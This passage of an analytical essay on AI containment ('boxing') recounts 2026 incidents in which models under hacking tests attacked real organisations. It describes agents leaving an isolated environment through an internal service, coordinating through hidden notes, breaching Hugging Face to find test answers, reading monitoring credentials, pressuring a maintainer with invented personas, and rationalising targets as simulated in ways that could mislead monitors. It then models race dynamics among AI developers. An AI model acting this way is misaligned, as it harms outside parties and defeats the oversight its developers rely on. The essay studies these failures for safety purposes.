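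These figures do not measure how much freedom the agents have. A company can let an agent read its calendar but not change it, or require a person to approve every payment, and many agents run their code in a sandbox. But while an oracle's keepers can read an answer and decide to do nothing, an agent's owner often approves actions before anyone has described them and finds out afterwards what they were. The connections also let outsiders influence the agent, since a web page it reads may contain a stranger's instructions.

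### Tasks with one right answer

Some valuable tasks need only a very narrow opening. Suppose mathematicians want to know whether a statement is true. They put it into the box in a formal language, and the AI looks for a proof. A small, separate program checks the proof, as in Tegmark and Omohundro's proposal, and shows the mathematicians only "proved" or "not proved". The proof may be a million lines long, but none of it has to leave the box.

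This is better than an ordinary yes-or-no question because a sound checker outputs "proved" only when there is a proof, which prevents the AI from lying by saying yes. The AI can still withhold a proof or try to attack the checker with a malformed one.

Long answers can be safe too, if there is only one correct answer. Someone might ask for the prime factors of a 600-digit number, in ascending order. Every number has exactly one such list, and an ordinary computer can check it by confirming that the factors are prime and multiplying them together. The answer runs to hundreds of digits, yet the AI cannot hide a message in it without making the answer wrong. The AI can choose only whether to answer and, if its keepers allow it, when.

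Few things people want from AI are like this. Many different programs can do the same job, and many different molecules might treat the same disease, so an AI asked for one of them has room to choose for reasons of its own. Even mathematicians usually want to know why a theorem is true, and they have to read the proof to find out.

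## How isolation fails inside one organisation

The keepers of every box described so far know which openings it has, but in a real organisation hardly anyone knows this at first hand. One engineer sets up the network, another checks it, and the machines may belong to a contractor. Everyone else relies on what those people tell them. If one of those people is wrong about a single setting, the box has an opening nobody intended.

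In the summer of 2026, several organisations found out that AI models had attacked real computer systems during tests of the models' hacking ability. In these tests, a model has to break into a practice network or program and retrieve a hidden piece of data, the "flag". The attacks went out over ordinary network connections and needed no heat, radio waves or other physical side effects. They are very good evidence about the keepers themselves, but have no bearing on whether keepers can close physical channels.

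### A connection nobody knew about

Irregular, one of the outside companies that build some of Anthropic's tests, provided practice networks with fictional companies for Anthropic's Claude models to attack. Each model was told in its instructions that it was in a simulation and had no internet access. Anthropic and Irregular both believed this, but the machines were online. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) attributes this to a misunderstanding between them and a wrong setting that neither had noticed.

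Anthropic looked for such problems only after OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that its models had broken out of a test. On 23 July, Anthropic stopped all its hacking tests and began searching the records of 141,006 runs in which Claude could have got online. By the next day it had found three incidents, the oldest from April.

In one incident, the fictional target had the same name as a real company's website. Claude Opus 4.7 had trouble reaching the fictional company, so in four runs it broke into the real one. It got into a database with several hundred rows of live data and, according to Anthropic's later account, deleted some records. In another, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded malicious software to a public library of code. The software was available for about an hour, and 15 real systems installed it. One belonged to a security company, whose database Mythos 5 then entered. In the third, an unreleased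 research model scanned roughly 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, but stopped after concluding that the company was real.

By the end of July, Anthropic had managed to reach two of the three organisations. Neither had noticed anything.

The July search missed a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic had used an AI agent to pick out the relevant records, and the agent overlooked a set of runs that also had internet access. Staff came across them in August while collecting records for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems. By then the attack had gone unnoticed for about seven months. Anthropic then widened the search to roughly 481 million records. An automatic first pass flagged 9.2 million of them for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The wider search found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious. Irregular had built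 the test environments in all four.

### A connection left open on purpose

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests new models, knew that its agents were online. They needed to download tools, and AISI wanted to measure what a model could do under the conditions a human attacker would have. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of one exercise with seven models. In 10 of those runs, agents went beyond the test and took 19 actions against real people or organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in 9 of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

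In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project. It invented several people and used them to press a maintainer to accept the code, but the maintainer refused. AISI found no real-world harm from any of the 19 actions, though it admits that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided because somebody was alert.

The actions took place between 25 and 28 July. On the morning of the 28th, AISI's security team saw unusual data leaving a research system, and within about an hour staff had shut down all the runs. The alarm came from general monitoring of AISI's network, and nobody had set up monitoring of the test itself as it ran.

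Under Yampolskiy's definition, none of this was an escape, because AISI had authorised the connection. The virtual machines separating the agents from AISI's other systems worked as intended, and no agent tried to break out of them, but the agents still attacked strangers.

AISI misjudged the risk of open internet access, which it had accepted for earlier, weaker models and did not reconsider quickly enough as the models improved. It already used finer network controls in all its other evaluations. The first of these actions came four days after OpenAI had publicly disclosed its own incident.

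### A boundary that gave way

OpenAI's case is the only one of the three in which models broke through a barrier. OpenAI (2026) described the test environment as "highly isolated", and staff had tested and validated it. The models got out through an internal service that OpenAI had left connected as a convenient way for them to install software. They then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for answers to the test.

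The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*. Inside OpenAI, they read 956 stored secrets, including credentials belonging to the company's security monitoring tool. Shared weaknesses like this make layers of defence less independent than they look. OpenAI found no effect on its customers' data.

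Hugging Face detected and stopped the attack on its systems, and announced it on 16 July without knowing whose agents had carried it out. OpenAI's staff realised four days later that the agents were theirs. But parts of OpenAI had known for weeks that something was wrong, as the dates in the table show. The dates come from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), except for the alert of 27 June, which Axios found in the company's longer technical report.

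| Date (2026) | What the agents did | What people at OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| 12 May | Began leaving notes for one another on an internal service | |
| 26 May | Reached the internet | In late May, one team saw agents exchanging notes and going online |
| 27 June | Used the notes to move through the network | A monitoring tool raised an alert, and on-call staff let the test continue |
| 4–5 July | Overloaded the service until it failed | Security staff opened an incident, closed one known route and later rebuilt the service |
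| 8 July | Got back online after the rebuild | Had restarted the hacking tests |
| 11–12 July | Broke into Hugging Face | |
| 19 July | Took control of one of OpenAI's own computing clusters | An alert led staff to begin stopping the tests |

From the first unintended internet access to the alert that ended the tests took 54 days.

OpenAI also let two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spend a total of six days at its offices trying to form their own view of what the models had done (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026). According to a summary in the Washington Examiner, they found that roughly 700 agents had attacked Hugging Face over six days, and that about 1,200 had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files (*Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking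 incident*, 2026).

However, OpenAI had asked them to look only at events between 7 and 13 July (Fortune, 2026). That period begins after the sightings in May, the alert in June and the failed service in early July. So there is independent evidence about how the agents behaved during the attack, but the evidence about how the company missed the warnings comes mostly from the company itself.

Two other developers have had similar incidents. Meta has said that one of its models hacked real systems during testing. Google confirmed in September that its Gemini model had entered the systems of three companies. *The Indian Express* called this the first known breakout by Google's AI.

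### Why nobody stopped it sooner

Some of the failures came from assumptions that would have been easy to test. Anthropic and Irregular could have found the open connection by trying to load a web page from inside the practice network. Anthropic lists checking all internet access before each test among the measures that could have prevented its incidents. Because the testers thought there was no internet access, they also told the model so, which gave it a reason to treat real companies as part of the exercise.

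All three organisations also gave models tasks that might have had no legitimate solution. OpenAI's test had 898 tasks, including 198 that none of its models had solved before the incident. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed in their notes to one another during the attack on Hugging Face. At AISI, an error in the instructions for some runs made it look as if no solution existed within the rules. At Anthropic, Claude turned to real companies in two of the incidents after failing to reach the fictional one. A person who couldn't finish an exercise would usually give up or ask for help, but these models kept going, for roughly 10 to 34 hours in the Anthropic cases, and looked for ways to succeed outside the exercise. Broken tasks don't fully explain this behaviour, because some of AISI's agents misbehaved even when they had everything they needed to solve the exercise properly.

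A security drive at one company won't reach a partner's machines unless somebody thinks to include them. In a drive that began in early April, Anthropic moved roughly 150 product engineers onto security and related work and set its computing clusters to block outgoing traffic by default. That same month, Claude was attacking a real organisation from a partner's machines. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) concedes that the drive had missed evaluations, "and third-party evaluations above all". When two companies share a box, each can easily assume that the other has checked the connection.

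At OpenAI, the trouble was mostly that people did not pass on what they knew to those who needed it. Another team had seen the notes between agents in May, but the leaders who responded to the failed service on 5 July did not know about them, or understand how much they mattered, so they treated the failure as a security fault. They closed a route, removed exposed credentials and rebuilt the service, which happened to erase the agents' notes, and then the tests started again. By 8 July the agents were back online and had rebuilt their message board. The repairs were sensible for a faulty service but inadequate for one that hundreds of agents were actively trying to get through.

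On 27 June, on-call staff at OpenAI investigated the alert, traced it to the agents, and decided it was not serious enough to stop for. Suspicious network activity is roughly what everyone expects from agents in a test of hacking ability. Babcock and colleagues had worried that developers might switch off a troublesome alarm, but nobody at OpenAI did that.

OpenAI was watching its programming assistants more closely than the models it had set to break into computers. It already had automatic monitors reading the reasoning of most of its internal coding agents and many models in training, but not of the models in these tests. OpenAI estimates that its monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face, although that estimate is for the system it had in late August. Anthropic monitored some high-risk tests as they ran, but for most it only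 reviewed a sample of records afterwards.

Permissions also caused trouble, because a permission can become dangerous as models improve, even if nobody changes it. AISI's internet access was the same in July as it had been for weaker models. OpenAI's software service was presumably a modest risk until models could find flaws in it that its makers did not know about. Organisations tend to review a decision when someone proposes to change it, and nobody had proposed changing these permissions.

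None of this requires a clever AI on the inside. In 2008, a malicious program spread through US military computer networks, including classified ones that had no direct connection to the public internet. William Lynn, then the deputy defence secretary, wrote in *Defending a New Domain* (*Foreign Affairs*, 2010) that it began when someone put an infected flash drive into a military laptop at a base in the Middle East. The program copied itself onto a network run by US Central Command and spread undetected, which made it possible to send data to servers under foreign control.

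No cables joined those networks, but staff carried files from one machine to another on removable drives, which acted as a slow network connection. People who relied on the separation had overlooked the drives, and Proctor and Neumann's warning about carrying data by hand came true. The military responded by banning removable drives for more than a year.

Lynn blamed a foreign intelligence agency for the 2008 program, so that program had authors outside who were waiting to hear from it, as Lampson's borrowed program did. The models in 2026 had no outside accomplice, which is an important difference, but they did not need one because they had a full internet connection and could act on the world directly.

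### What Anthropic took back

In its July account, Anthropic judged the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment (making the models behave as intended). The models had attacked real companies because they believed they were in a simulation, and the newest of the three had stopped once it realised otherwise. On this view, the remedy would mainly be to fix the test environments.

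In September, Anthropic withdrew most of this, saying it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on what Claude said about them. Researchers had since restarted Mythos 5 from various points in the record of its attack, after editing the evidence it saw. Making it clearer that the systems were real barely changed what the model did, and it stopped only when the evidence was unmistakable. When the researchers showed separate copies the same evidence piece by piece, without the history of the task, those copies were much more likely to recognise a real system.

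Anthropic concluded that its models interpreted evidence in whatever way let them carry on, and that they were willing to do harm to finish a narrow task. The newest model's good behaviour also looked less impressive because it kept attacking in most reruns.

In a separate investigation of the AISI case, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the exercise in simulation and found similar results. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated people. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Models from other developers showed the same tendencies, but less strongly.

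The revision matters to anyone building a box because it shows that the other layers are less reliable too. If the models had only been misinformed, accurate instructions would have been a second line of defence, but a model that explains away the evidence is much harder to stop by informing it. It can also mislead a monitor. Anthropic found in tests that some new monitors, which read a model's reasoning after the fact, would have missed the Mythos 5 attack because they accepted the model's argument that everything was simulated.

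Later models may not be safer. In Anthropic's simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models. But AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) found that OpenAI's new model went out of bounds more often than two earlier ones. Both results come from simulations, and a model that recognises a simulation may behave differently outside one.

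METR has agreed to investigate all four of Anthropic's incidents. It will initially have eight weeks, with access to records from outside the period of the incidents and to employees permitted to share confidential information. These terms are much broader than what OpenAI offered. METR's October critique of Anthropic's safety claims, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), was separate and relied only on the company's own August risk report. The Decoder reported that METR has also urged all AI companies to keep systematic logs of such incidents and to have independent researchers investigate, or at least review, the worst ones.

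### New rules

Anthropic admitted in August that it had been relying largely on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. It paused outside partners' hacking tests of unreleased models, then restarted them under new rules. By default the environment must have no internet access, and someone must confirm this before every test. Partners must check that the task has a solution and monitor the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic during the test.

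Under one of the rules, partners should write "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access". The instruction is clear even if someone has left the model connected by mistake. In that case the statement about access would be false, and a model that discovered this would have to guess what else is wrong.

Before the test, partners should also ask the model to try to break out of its own box, under close supervision, without internet access and ideally inside a second box. This should catch most configuration errors. It relies on the model to stop and report when it gets out, which is a concern given what Anthropic had just learned about Mythos 5. The second box is presumably there in case the model doesn't.

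OpenAI now requires monitoring whenever models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools in training or testing. It has also written clearer rules about who must respond to a warning, who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it. For the most severe alerts, responders should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This is probably the most useful change because it makes pausing the default, whereas on 27 June the on-call staff needed a reason to stop the test. The new rule would have applied that day only if the alert had counted as one of the most severe.

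AISI staff now have to justify internet access each time they use it. AISI is also adding live monitoring, and iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reported that AISI had searched around 40,000 older records for similar behaviour. In October, AISI (2026) set the standard that a test environment must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected, which its July arrangements would have failed to meet.

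OpenAI acknowledged that these measures had caused significant expense and delay to its research. Its largest planned training run was still on hold in late August.

### Were these fair tests of a box?

A defender of boxing could object that the organisations had deliberately turned off other safeguards. The models customers use have filters that block hacking. Anthropic calculates that the filters on one of its public models would have stopped its three main incidents. OpenAI found that running its models with the instructions and software from its public product could reduce their tendency to compromise infrastructure during the same test more than a hundredfold. So the incidents are poor evidence of how often ordinary use of AI leads to break-ins.

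They are much better evidence about boxes, though. Developers turn the filters off to find out what a new model can do. They have to do this before release, when they know less about the model than they ever will again, and the box has to contain it without the filters' help. Babcock and colleagues had this use of containment in mind in 2016.

The remedies are also quite ordinary, such as checking a connection before relying on it and telling a colleague about a strange alert. Organisations can therefore reduce these failures without new research. But the organisations involved already knew most of this. AISI publishes guidelines on how to match a sandbox to a test, and Anthropic was in the middle of the largest security effort it has described since it began building Claude. Competent people with money and good intentions still left these gaps, and there is no obvious reason to expect better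 from a smaller or more hurried team.

Developers now run so many tests that they can expect even rare mistakes to happen, which makes perfect isolation harder. Six of the 141,006 runs that Anthropic first searched attacked a real organisation, or about one in 23,500. Even at that low rate, a million runs would include about 43 attacks. The true rate could differ a lot, because four of the six were repeats of one faulty exercise, and the search missed a seventh run.

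The most direct defence of isolation comes from Anthropic, which believes that none of its four incidents would have happened if the environments had been cut off from the internet as intended. This is probably right, because the models used internet access that had been left open and made no deliberate attempt to break out of the test environment. But isolation might not stop such models every time. In tests that Anthropic built afterwards, some of which no model could complete without probing or breaking the sandbox boundary, Mythos 5 was the most willing of the models tested to leave its sandbox or act against outsiders. AISI could also have prevented its incident by keeping its agents offline, but the test would have been less realistic.

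That defence doesn't cover OpenAI, whose staff had isolated the agents and tested the isolation. Their assurance depended on the software service doing only what its makers intended, but the service had flaws that its makers had never found. The physical argument depends on the same gap between a model of the box and the real box, but here the gap was in software, where AI is already good at finding flaws. Without the service, the agents would have needed another way out, but their test would have been harder to run. OpenAI has since added controls so that compromising one service is no longer enough to reach the internet. Its staff can test those controls against every attack they can think of, and they have started using OpenAI's own models to find more.

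## Why every project would have to isolate, and why some would not

OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI all meant to keep their models contained. The social argument also covers projects that would not try to. Its first three premises are that one unboxed dangerous AGI is enough to cause a catastrophe (S1), that many projects could build one (S2), and that boxing has some drawback for each of them (S3).

### The lowest stretch of the wall

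If each resident of a low island maintains the stretch of sea wall in front of their own land, the water comes in at the lowest stretch, so a resident who builds higher than everyone else gains nothing. Economists call this a weakest-link good, a shared benefit whose level depends only on whoever contributes least. In *From weakest-link to best-shot*, Hirshleifer (1983) contrasted it with ordinary public goods, where everyone's contributions add up, and with "best-shot" goods, where only the largest contribution counts. The search for a vaccine is roughly a best-shot good, because one success is enough for everybody.

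If S1 is true, universal isolation is a weakest-link good.

Hirshleifer's main result was encouraging. He found that undersupply is considerably milder for weakest-link goods than for ordinary public goods, and worse for best-shot goods. People usually supply too little of an ordinary public good because they can rely on what others contribute. On the island, nobody can make up for a neighbour's low wall, so a resident who builds too low gets wet along with everyone else. *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* (Harrison and Hirshleifer, 1989) tested the prediction on people who contributed in turn, and the results strongly confirmed it.

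A developer that fears AGI therefore has a good reason to box its own, as long as it expects the others to do the same. If it thinks one of them has not boxed its AGI at all, it no longer has that reason. Uncertainty about other developers' costs is also a problem. Barbieri and Malueg, in *Voluntary Provision of Public Goods with Private Information*, analyse a weakest-link good where each participant knows only their own cost of contributing. Several outcomes are possible, and even the best is inefficient. AI developers are also worse off than the islanders because some of them do not believe the danger is real.

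### Ten projects or a hundred

Suppose that each of n projects keeps its AGI contained with probability p, and that the projects succeed or fail independently. The chance that all of them succeed is

pⁿ

| Projects | p = 0.9 | p = 0.99 | p = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.59 | 0.95 | 0.995 |
| 10 | 0.35 | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| 50 | 0.005 | 0.61 | 0.95 |
| 100 | 0.00003 | 0.37 | 0.90 |

For a 90% chance that none of 50 projects fails, each must have less than about a 1 in 475 chance of failing. Running projects for longer has the same effect as adding more of them. If each of ten projects has a 1% chance of failing per year, the chance that none fails in ten years is 37%.

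The independence assumption is wrong, though, because many projects build their boxes from the same few products and copy one another's methods. Shared flaws make the layers of a single box less reliable, but across projects they make catastrophe less likely for a given p. One failure is enough for catastrophe, and the chance of having none is higher if failures happen together. If 50 projects used the same container, and their only risk was a 1% chance that it had a fatal flaw, the chance that all 50 boxes held would be 0.99 instead of 0.61. If half of each project's 1% came from the shared flaw and half from its own mistakes, the chance would be about 0.77.

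This is less comforting than it looks, because one project's failure can cause another's, for example if an escaped AI attacks other developers' systems. A mistake that everyone makes may also mean that p was much lower than anyone thought. By the autumn of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, AISI, Meta and Google had all reported that models under test had attacked or entered real systems. If each had had an independent 1% chance of such an incident, the chance of all five having one would have been one in ten billion. Either 1% was far too low or they were making similar mistakes, and probably both.

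### Counting the projects

In 2017, Seth Baum of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, a think tank, tried to count every AGI project in the world. His paper, *A Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy*, lists 45 projects in 30 countries. Most of the projects were not working on safety. The survey also found that many shared staff or a parent organisation, which is another reason to doubt that they would fail independently.

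McKenna Fitzgerald, Aaron Boddy and Baum repeated the survey three years later. GCRI's *2020 Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* lists 72 projects in 37 countries. Using better methods, they also found that 70 projects had existed in 2017, so the first survey had missed more than a third of them and the number had hardly grown since. They treat 72 as a lower bound because the survey would miss a project that published nothing.

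These figures are now mostly of historical interest. They count projects that were trying to build AGI, whether or not they had any prospect of succeeding, so they were never estimates of n. The largest project had more than a hundred times as many staff as the smallest.

Far fewer developers are near the frontier. *Leading AI companies*, a listing by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI development, attributes the most powerful systems to "a handful" of companies and laboratories as of November 2026. The group's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) covers the computing power of five of the top developers.

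Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score, gives a somewhat wider count. In the scores the group had published by May 2026, at least seven developers had a model within ten points of the best one: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta in the United States, and Moonshot, Alibaba and Z.ai in China. Ten points is a little more than the gap between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which came out about eight months apart.

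Counting by computing power gives a slightly larger number. By mid-2025, Epoch AI had identified 33 models trained with at least 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, a threshold that also appears in European law. Twelve developers in the United States, China, France and Saudi Arabia had made them.

So n is between five and a dozen, if today's frontier developers are the right ones to count. With p at 0.99, the chance that all of them stay contained is between 0.89 and 0.95, compared with 0.37 for a hundred projects.

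Money is the main reason so few organisations could build a dangerous AGI, and it is also the best objection to S2. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. China's six leading AI firms together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic earn from AI. If building a dangerous AGI takes a budget like Anthropic's, very few organisations will be able to do it.

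However, the objection holds only if the most advanced models remain the only dangerous ones. Building those models keeps getting more expensive, but any fixed level of ability gets cheaper as chips and training methods improve. Epoch AI projected how many models would pass particular computing thresholds and concluded that regulators would have to cope with a large number of them or keep raising the threshold. An AI capable of causing a catastrophe would still be as dangerous after a better one came out. The first such system might come from one of five companies, and a few years later dozens of companies might be able to build its equal.

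How fast this happens depends on economics that nobody can predict well. *Who Wins AI?* (Gahntz, 2026) describes four possible futures for the AI market. In one, the cost of training and running capable models falls sharply and more companies catch up. In another, each generation needs more computing power, data and capital than the last, so only the technology giants can compete. S2 would clearly be true in the first of these futures. In the second, it would depend mostly on whether the giants shared their models.

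### Weights that anyone can download

A closed model runs on computers that its developer owns or rents, and customers send it requests. Some developers instead release models with open weights, which means they publish the weights, and anyone with enough hardware can copy them and run the model.

After that, the developer can no longer contain the model, because it can't switch off the copies, watch what they do or take them back. Everyone who runs the model would have to build their own box, so n becomes the number of people with a working copy instead of the number of developers. If 10,000 people ran a dangerous model, and each kept it contained with probability 0.999, the chance that all of them succeeded would be about one in 22,000.

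Developers can train a model to refuse dangerous requests, but this gives little protection once other people have the weights. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* explains that the safeguards are easy to bypass because nobody controls access. Sometimes users don't need to bypass them. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, examined GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026. The model's safeguards allowed it to help develop software attacks and blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than those of the American models CAISI used for comparison.

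CAISI thought GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model when it came out. Overall, it was about as capable as GPT-5.2, a closed model from the previous December.

The gap between open and closed models is small at hacking too, and for a while it was shrinking. AISI's tests put GLM-5.2 four to seven months behind the closed frontier, whereas earlier open models had been six to ten months behind. In October 2026, Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3 was by then the best open model at hacking and scored about as well as closed models had six or seven months earlier. The two groups use different tests, so this doesn't show that the gap has widened again. AISI had seen some of its largest jumps in hacking ability in two closed models in April 2026, and with a lag of this length, open models would have the same abilities by about the end of the year.

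Nobody has shown that any of these models is a dangerous AGI in the sense S1 requires. A developer that usually publishes its weights could also withhold those of a model it feared was dangerous. But every developer with such a model would have to recognise the danger before publishing the weights, because it could not undo the release afterwards.

Open models also help defenders. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help protect itself while OpenAI's agents were attacking it. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that the systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more. A critic in the same article calls that overstated, because a criminal gang can change its tactics in a week, faster than a hospital can. The two sides dispute whether open weights do more good than harm,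 but both can agree that nobody can box a model once its weights are released.

### Reasons to do without a box

Keeping an AI boxed makes it less useful, and Sotala and Yampolskiy conclude that this makes universal boxing less likely. They describe several kinds of owner who might turn a confined, question-answering AI into one that acts on its own.

The most ordinary motive for not isolating an AI is profit. Trading programs already buy and sell within fractions of a second, too fast for anyone to check each decision. A firm that made its AI wait for approval would lose to firms that didn't, so Sotala and Yampolskiy expect traders to adopt most advances towards AGI quickly. Such a firm might release its AI without ever deciding to, by removing one delay after another.

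Armies have a similar problem. At the time of the survey, the US military hoped to move from a person "in the loop", who orders each attack, to one "on the loop", who supervises the machine and can intervene. Some missile defence systems already gave their operators only seconds to accept or override the computer's plan. Sotala and Yampolskiy expect the same shift away from direct human control wherever the stakes are high, opponents compete and speed matters.

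The economist James Miller argues that desperate people might also free an AI. Someone who is dying, or whose side is losing a war, may prefer a small chance of rescue by a dangerous AI to near-certain death. Miller points out that this would be rational for a person who cares mainly about their own survival. Such people are probably rare among the keepers of advanced AI, but warnings would do little to deter them, because they could accept everything in S1 and still open the box.

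Other designers might free an AI because they think an advanced mind deserves its freedom. Sotala and Yampolskiy cite two writers who go further and argue that human extinction might not matter if more intelligent or better-behaved machines replaced us. Hardly anyone agrees with them, but because this is a weakest-link problem, the size of the minority matters less than whether anyone in it has an AGI.

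Perhaps the most common reason not to isolate an AI is that its owner sees no danger. The survey also covers researchers who think AGI will have no motive to act against people, or that it will arrive slowly enough to deal with later. A team that agrees with them will see a strong box as a burden with no benefit. In 2020, GCRI found clusters of projects, mainly in universities and small companies, that were not active on safety.

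Developers who see the danger may still find a strong box too expensive. That complaint led Babcock and colleagues to recommend light containment, though they thought it unlikely to be enough for an AGI that could improve itself. By the time a project needs a stronger box, its AI will also be worth far more outside it.

S3 is weaker for light containment, which can pay for itself. A company whose agents break into other people's computers may lose customers and face lawsuits, so it has selfish reasons to check its network settings. But these reasons justify only measures much lighter than strict isolation, which would also stop the agents from doing the work that customers pay for.

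### A race with known positions

Miller also expects developers to take more risks when there are more of them, because each will reason that if it holds back, another will take the risk first. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this kind of reasoning mathematically.

Several teams race to build the first AI. Each has a capability c, between 0 and some maximum µ, and chooses a level of safety s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds the first AI. That AI works as intended with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

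A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. If e is 0, the team doesn't mind who wins, and if e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Now suppose every team knows every other team's capability, and the leader is ahead of the runner-up by Δ. The leader picks a safety level s, and the runner-up has two options.

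- It can stay behind. The leader's AI then works with probability s, which is worth s(1 − e) to the runner-up.
- It can overtake by cutting its own safety to just below s − Δ. Its AI then works with about that probability, so overtaking is worth about s − Δ.

The runner-up will stay behind as long as

s(1 − e) ≥ s − Δ

which simplifies to

s ≤ Δ / e

The leader wants as much safety as it can have without being overtaken, so it chooses a safety level of Δ/e, or complete safety if Δ is larger than e. Armstrong and colleagues give the same formula.

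With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, the leader's safety is 0.4, so there is a 60% chance of disaster. Staying behind is worth 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 to the runner-up, and overtaking is worth 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.2, so the runner-up gains nothing by reducing its safety to get ahead. If the lead were only 0.1, safety would fall to 0.2. If the enmity were also 0.1, the leader could be completely safe without giving the runner-up a reason to overtake.

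In this model, the leader would like to be careful and knows exactly what it is risking. It accepts a 60% chance of disaster anyway, because being more careful would let an even more reckless team win the race.

Extra teams make this worse by shrinking the lead. The average gap between the best two of n teams is µ/(n + 1), so it is 0.33 for two teams and 0.09 for ten if µ is 1. The paper also covers races in which teams know only their own capability, or do not know even their own. The table shows the chance of disaster, calculated from the paper's formulas, when µ is 1 and e is 0.5.

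| Teams | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 10 | 80% | 83% | 82% |

Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that a race is safest when the teams don't know where they stand. They can't tell whether cutting corners would win the race, so they have less reason to do it.

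The table also depends heavily on µ. When µ is 1, a team that drops every precaution can make up for the largest possible difference in ability. If ability matters ten times as much, so that µ is 10, the chance of disaster with five teams and full information falls from 67% to about 12%. This supports using boxes that hardly slow a team down, because the team would gain little by dropping them.

Some of the model's assumptions are hard to defend. It assumes that all teams dislike one another equally, that their capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and µ, and that they all judge the risk of disaster correctly. A team that thought the risk was imaginary would drop its precautions much sooner. The model also assumes that only the first AI matters, so a losing team's carelessness does no harm, whereas pⁿ assumes that every project has to succeed. Extra projects are dangerous in both calculations,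 in the race because they frighten the leader and in pⁿ because any of them may fail.

The model seems to describe the present competition fairly well in two respects. Developers know roughly where they stand, since they publish test results, and their leads are short. A chart by Globaia, based on Epoch AI's index, shows the record passing between laboratories 12 times since March 2023, about once every four months. Boxing also slows developers down, because they use their current AI to build the next one. By October 2026, the value of coding agents' work for OpenAI's researchers, measured at the prices customers pay, had been doubling roughly every month. But nobody knows how to convert a lead of four months into a value of Δ, so the model can't be used to estimate how safe today's leader is.

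### The most optimistic decides

Someone might open a box without being greedy, desperate or in a hurry. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016), by Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg, describes how this could happen. Suppose several people can each take an action that would affect everyone, and all of them want what is best for the world. Each will act if they estimate that the action would do more good than harm. Since one person is enough, the outcome depends on whoever has the most favourable estimate, and that person is more likely than the others to have made a mistake.

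Suppose that connecting a certain kind of AGI to the internet would do 1 unit of harm overall. Several developers have such an AGI, and each estimates the effect with a random error that follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. A single developer has a 16% chance of wrongly concluding that the connection would do good. The chance that at least one developer does so is 58% with five developers and 82% with ten, even though none of them is careless and most would have kept their AGI isolated.

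The numbers are based on the assumption that the developers judge independently. In practice, they read the same research and hire one another's staff, so their errors would probably be similar, and the chance would be somewhere between 16% and the higher figures. A developer who knew about the curse could also allow for it. If nine others have a similar system and none has connected it, that is evidence that the tenth developer's optimism is a mistake. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg recommend roughly this kind of deference to the group. Their advice is hard to follow in a race, because a rival's caution also looks like a chance to get ahead.

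### One escape may not be enough

The argument so far assumes S1, which is true by definition if "dangerous" means "able to cause a catastrophe as soon as nobody is containing it". But that definition makes S2 much harder to support, because it counts only projects that could build something the rest of the world couldn't stop. If "dangerous" means only "able to do serious damage", many more projects qualify, but one escape might not cause a catastrophe.

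Sotala and Yampolskiy make a more careful claim than S1. They say that most AGIs, perhaps nearly all, and not just some, must be either safe or unable to do considerable harm. This allows for a few failures that other people contain.

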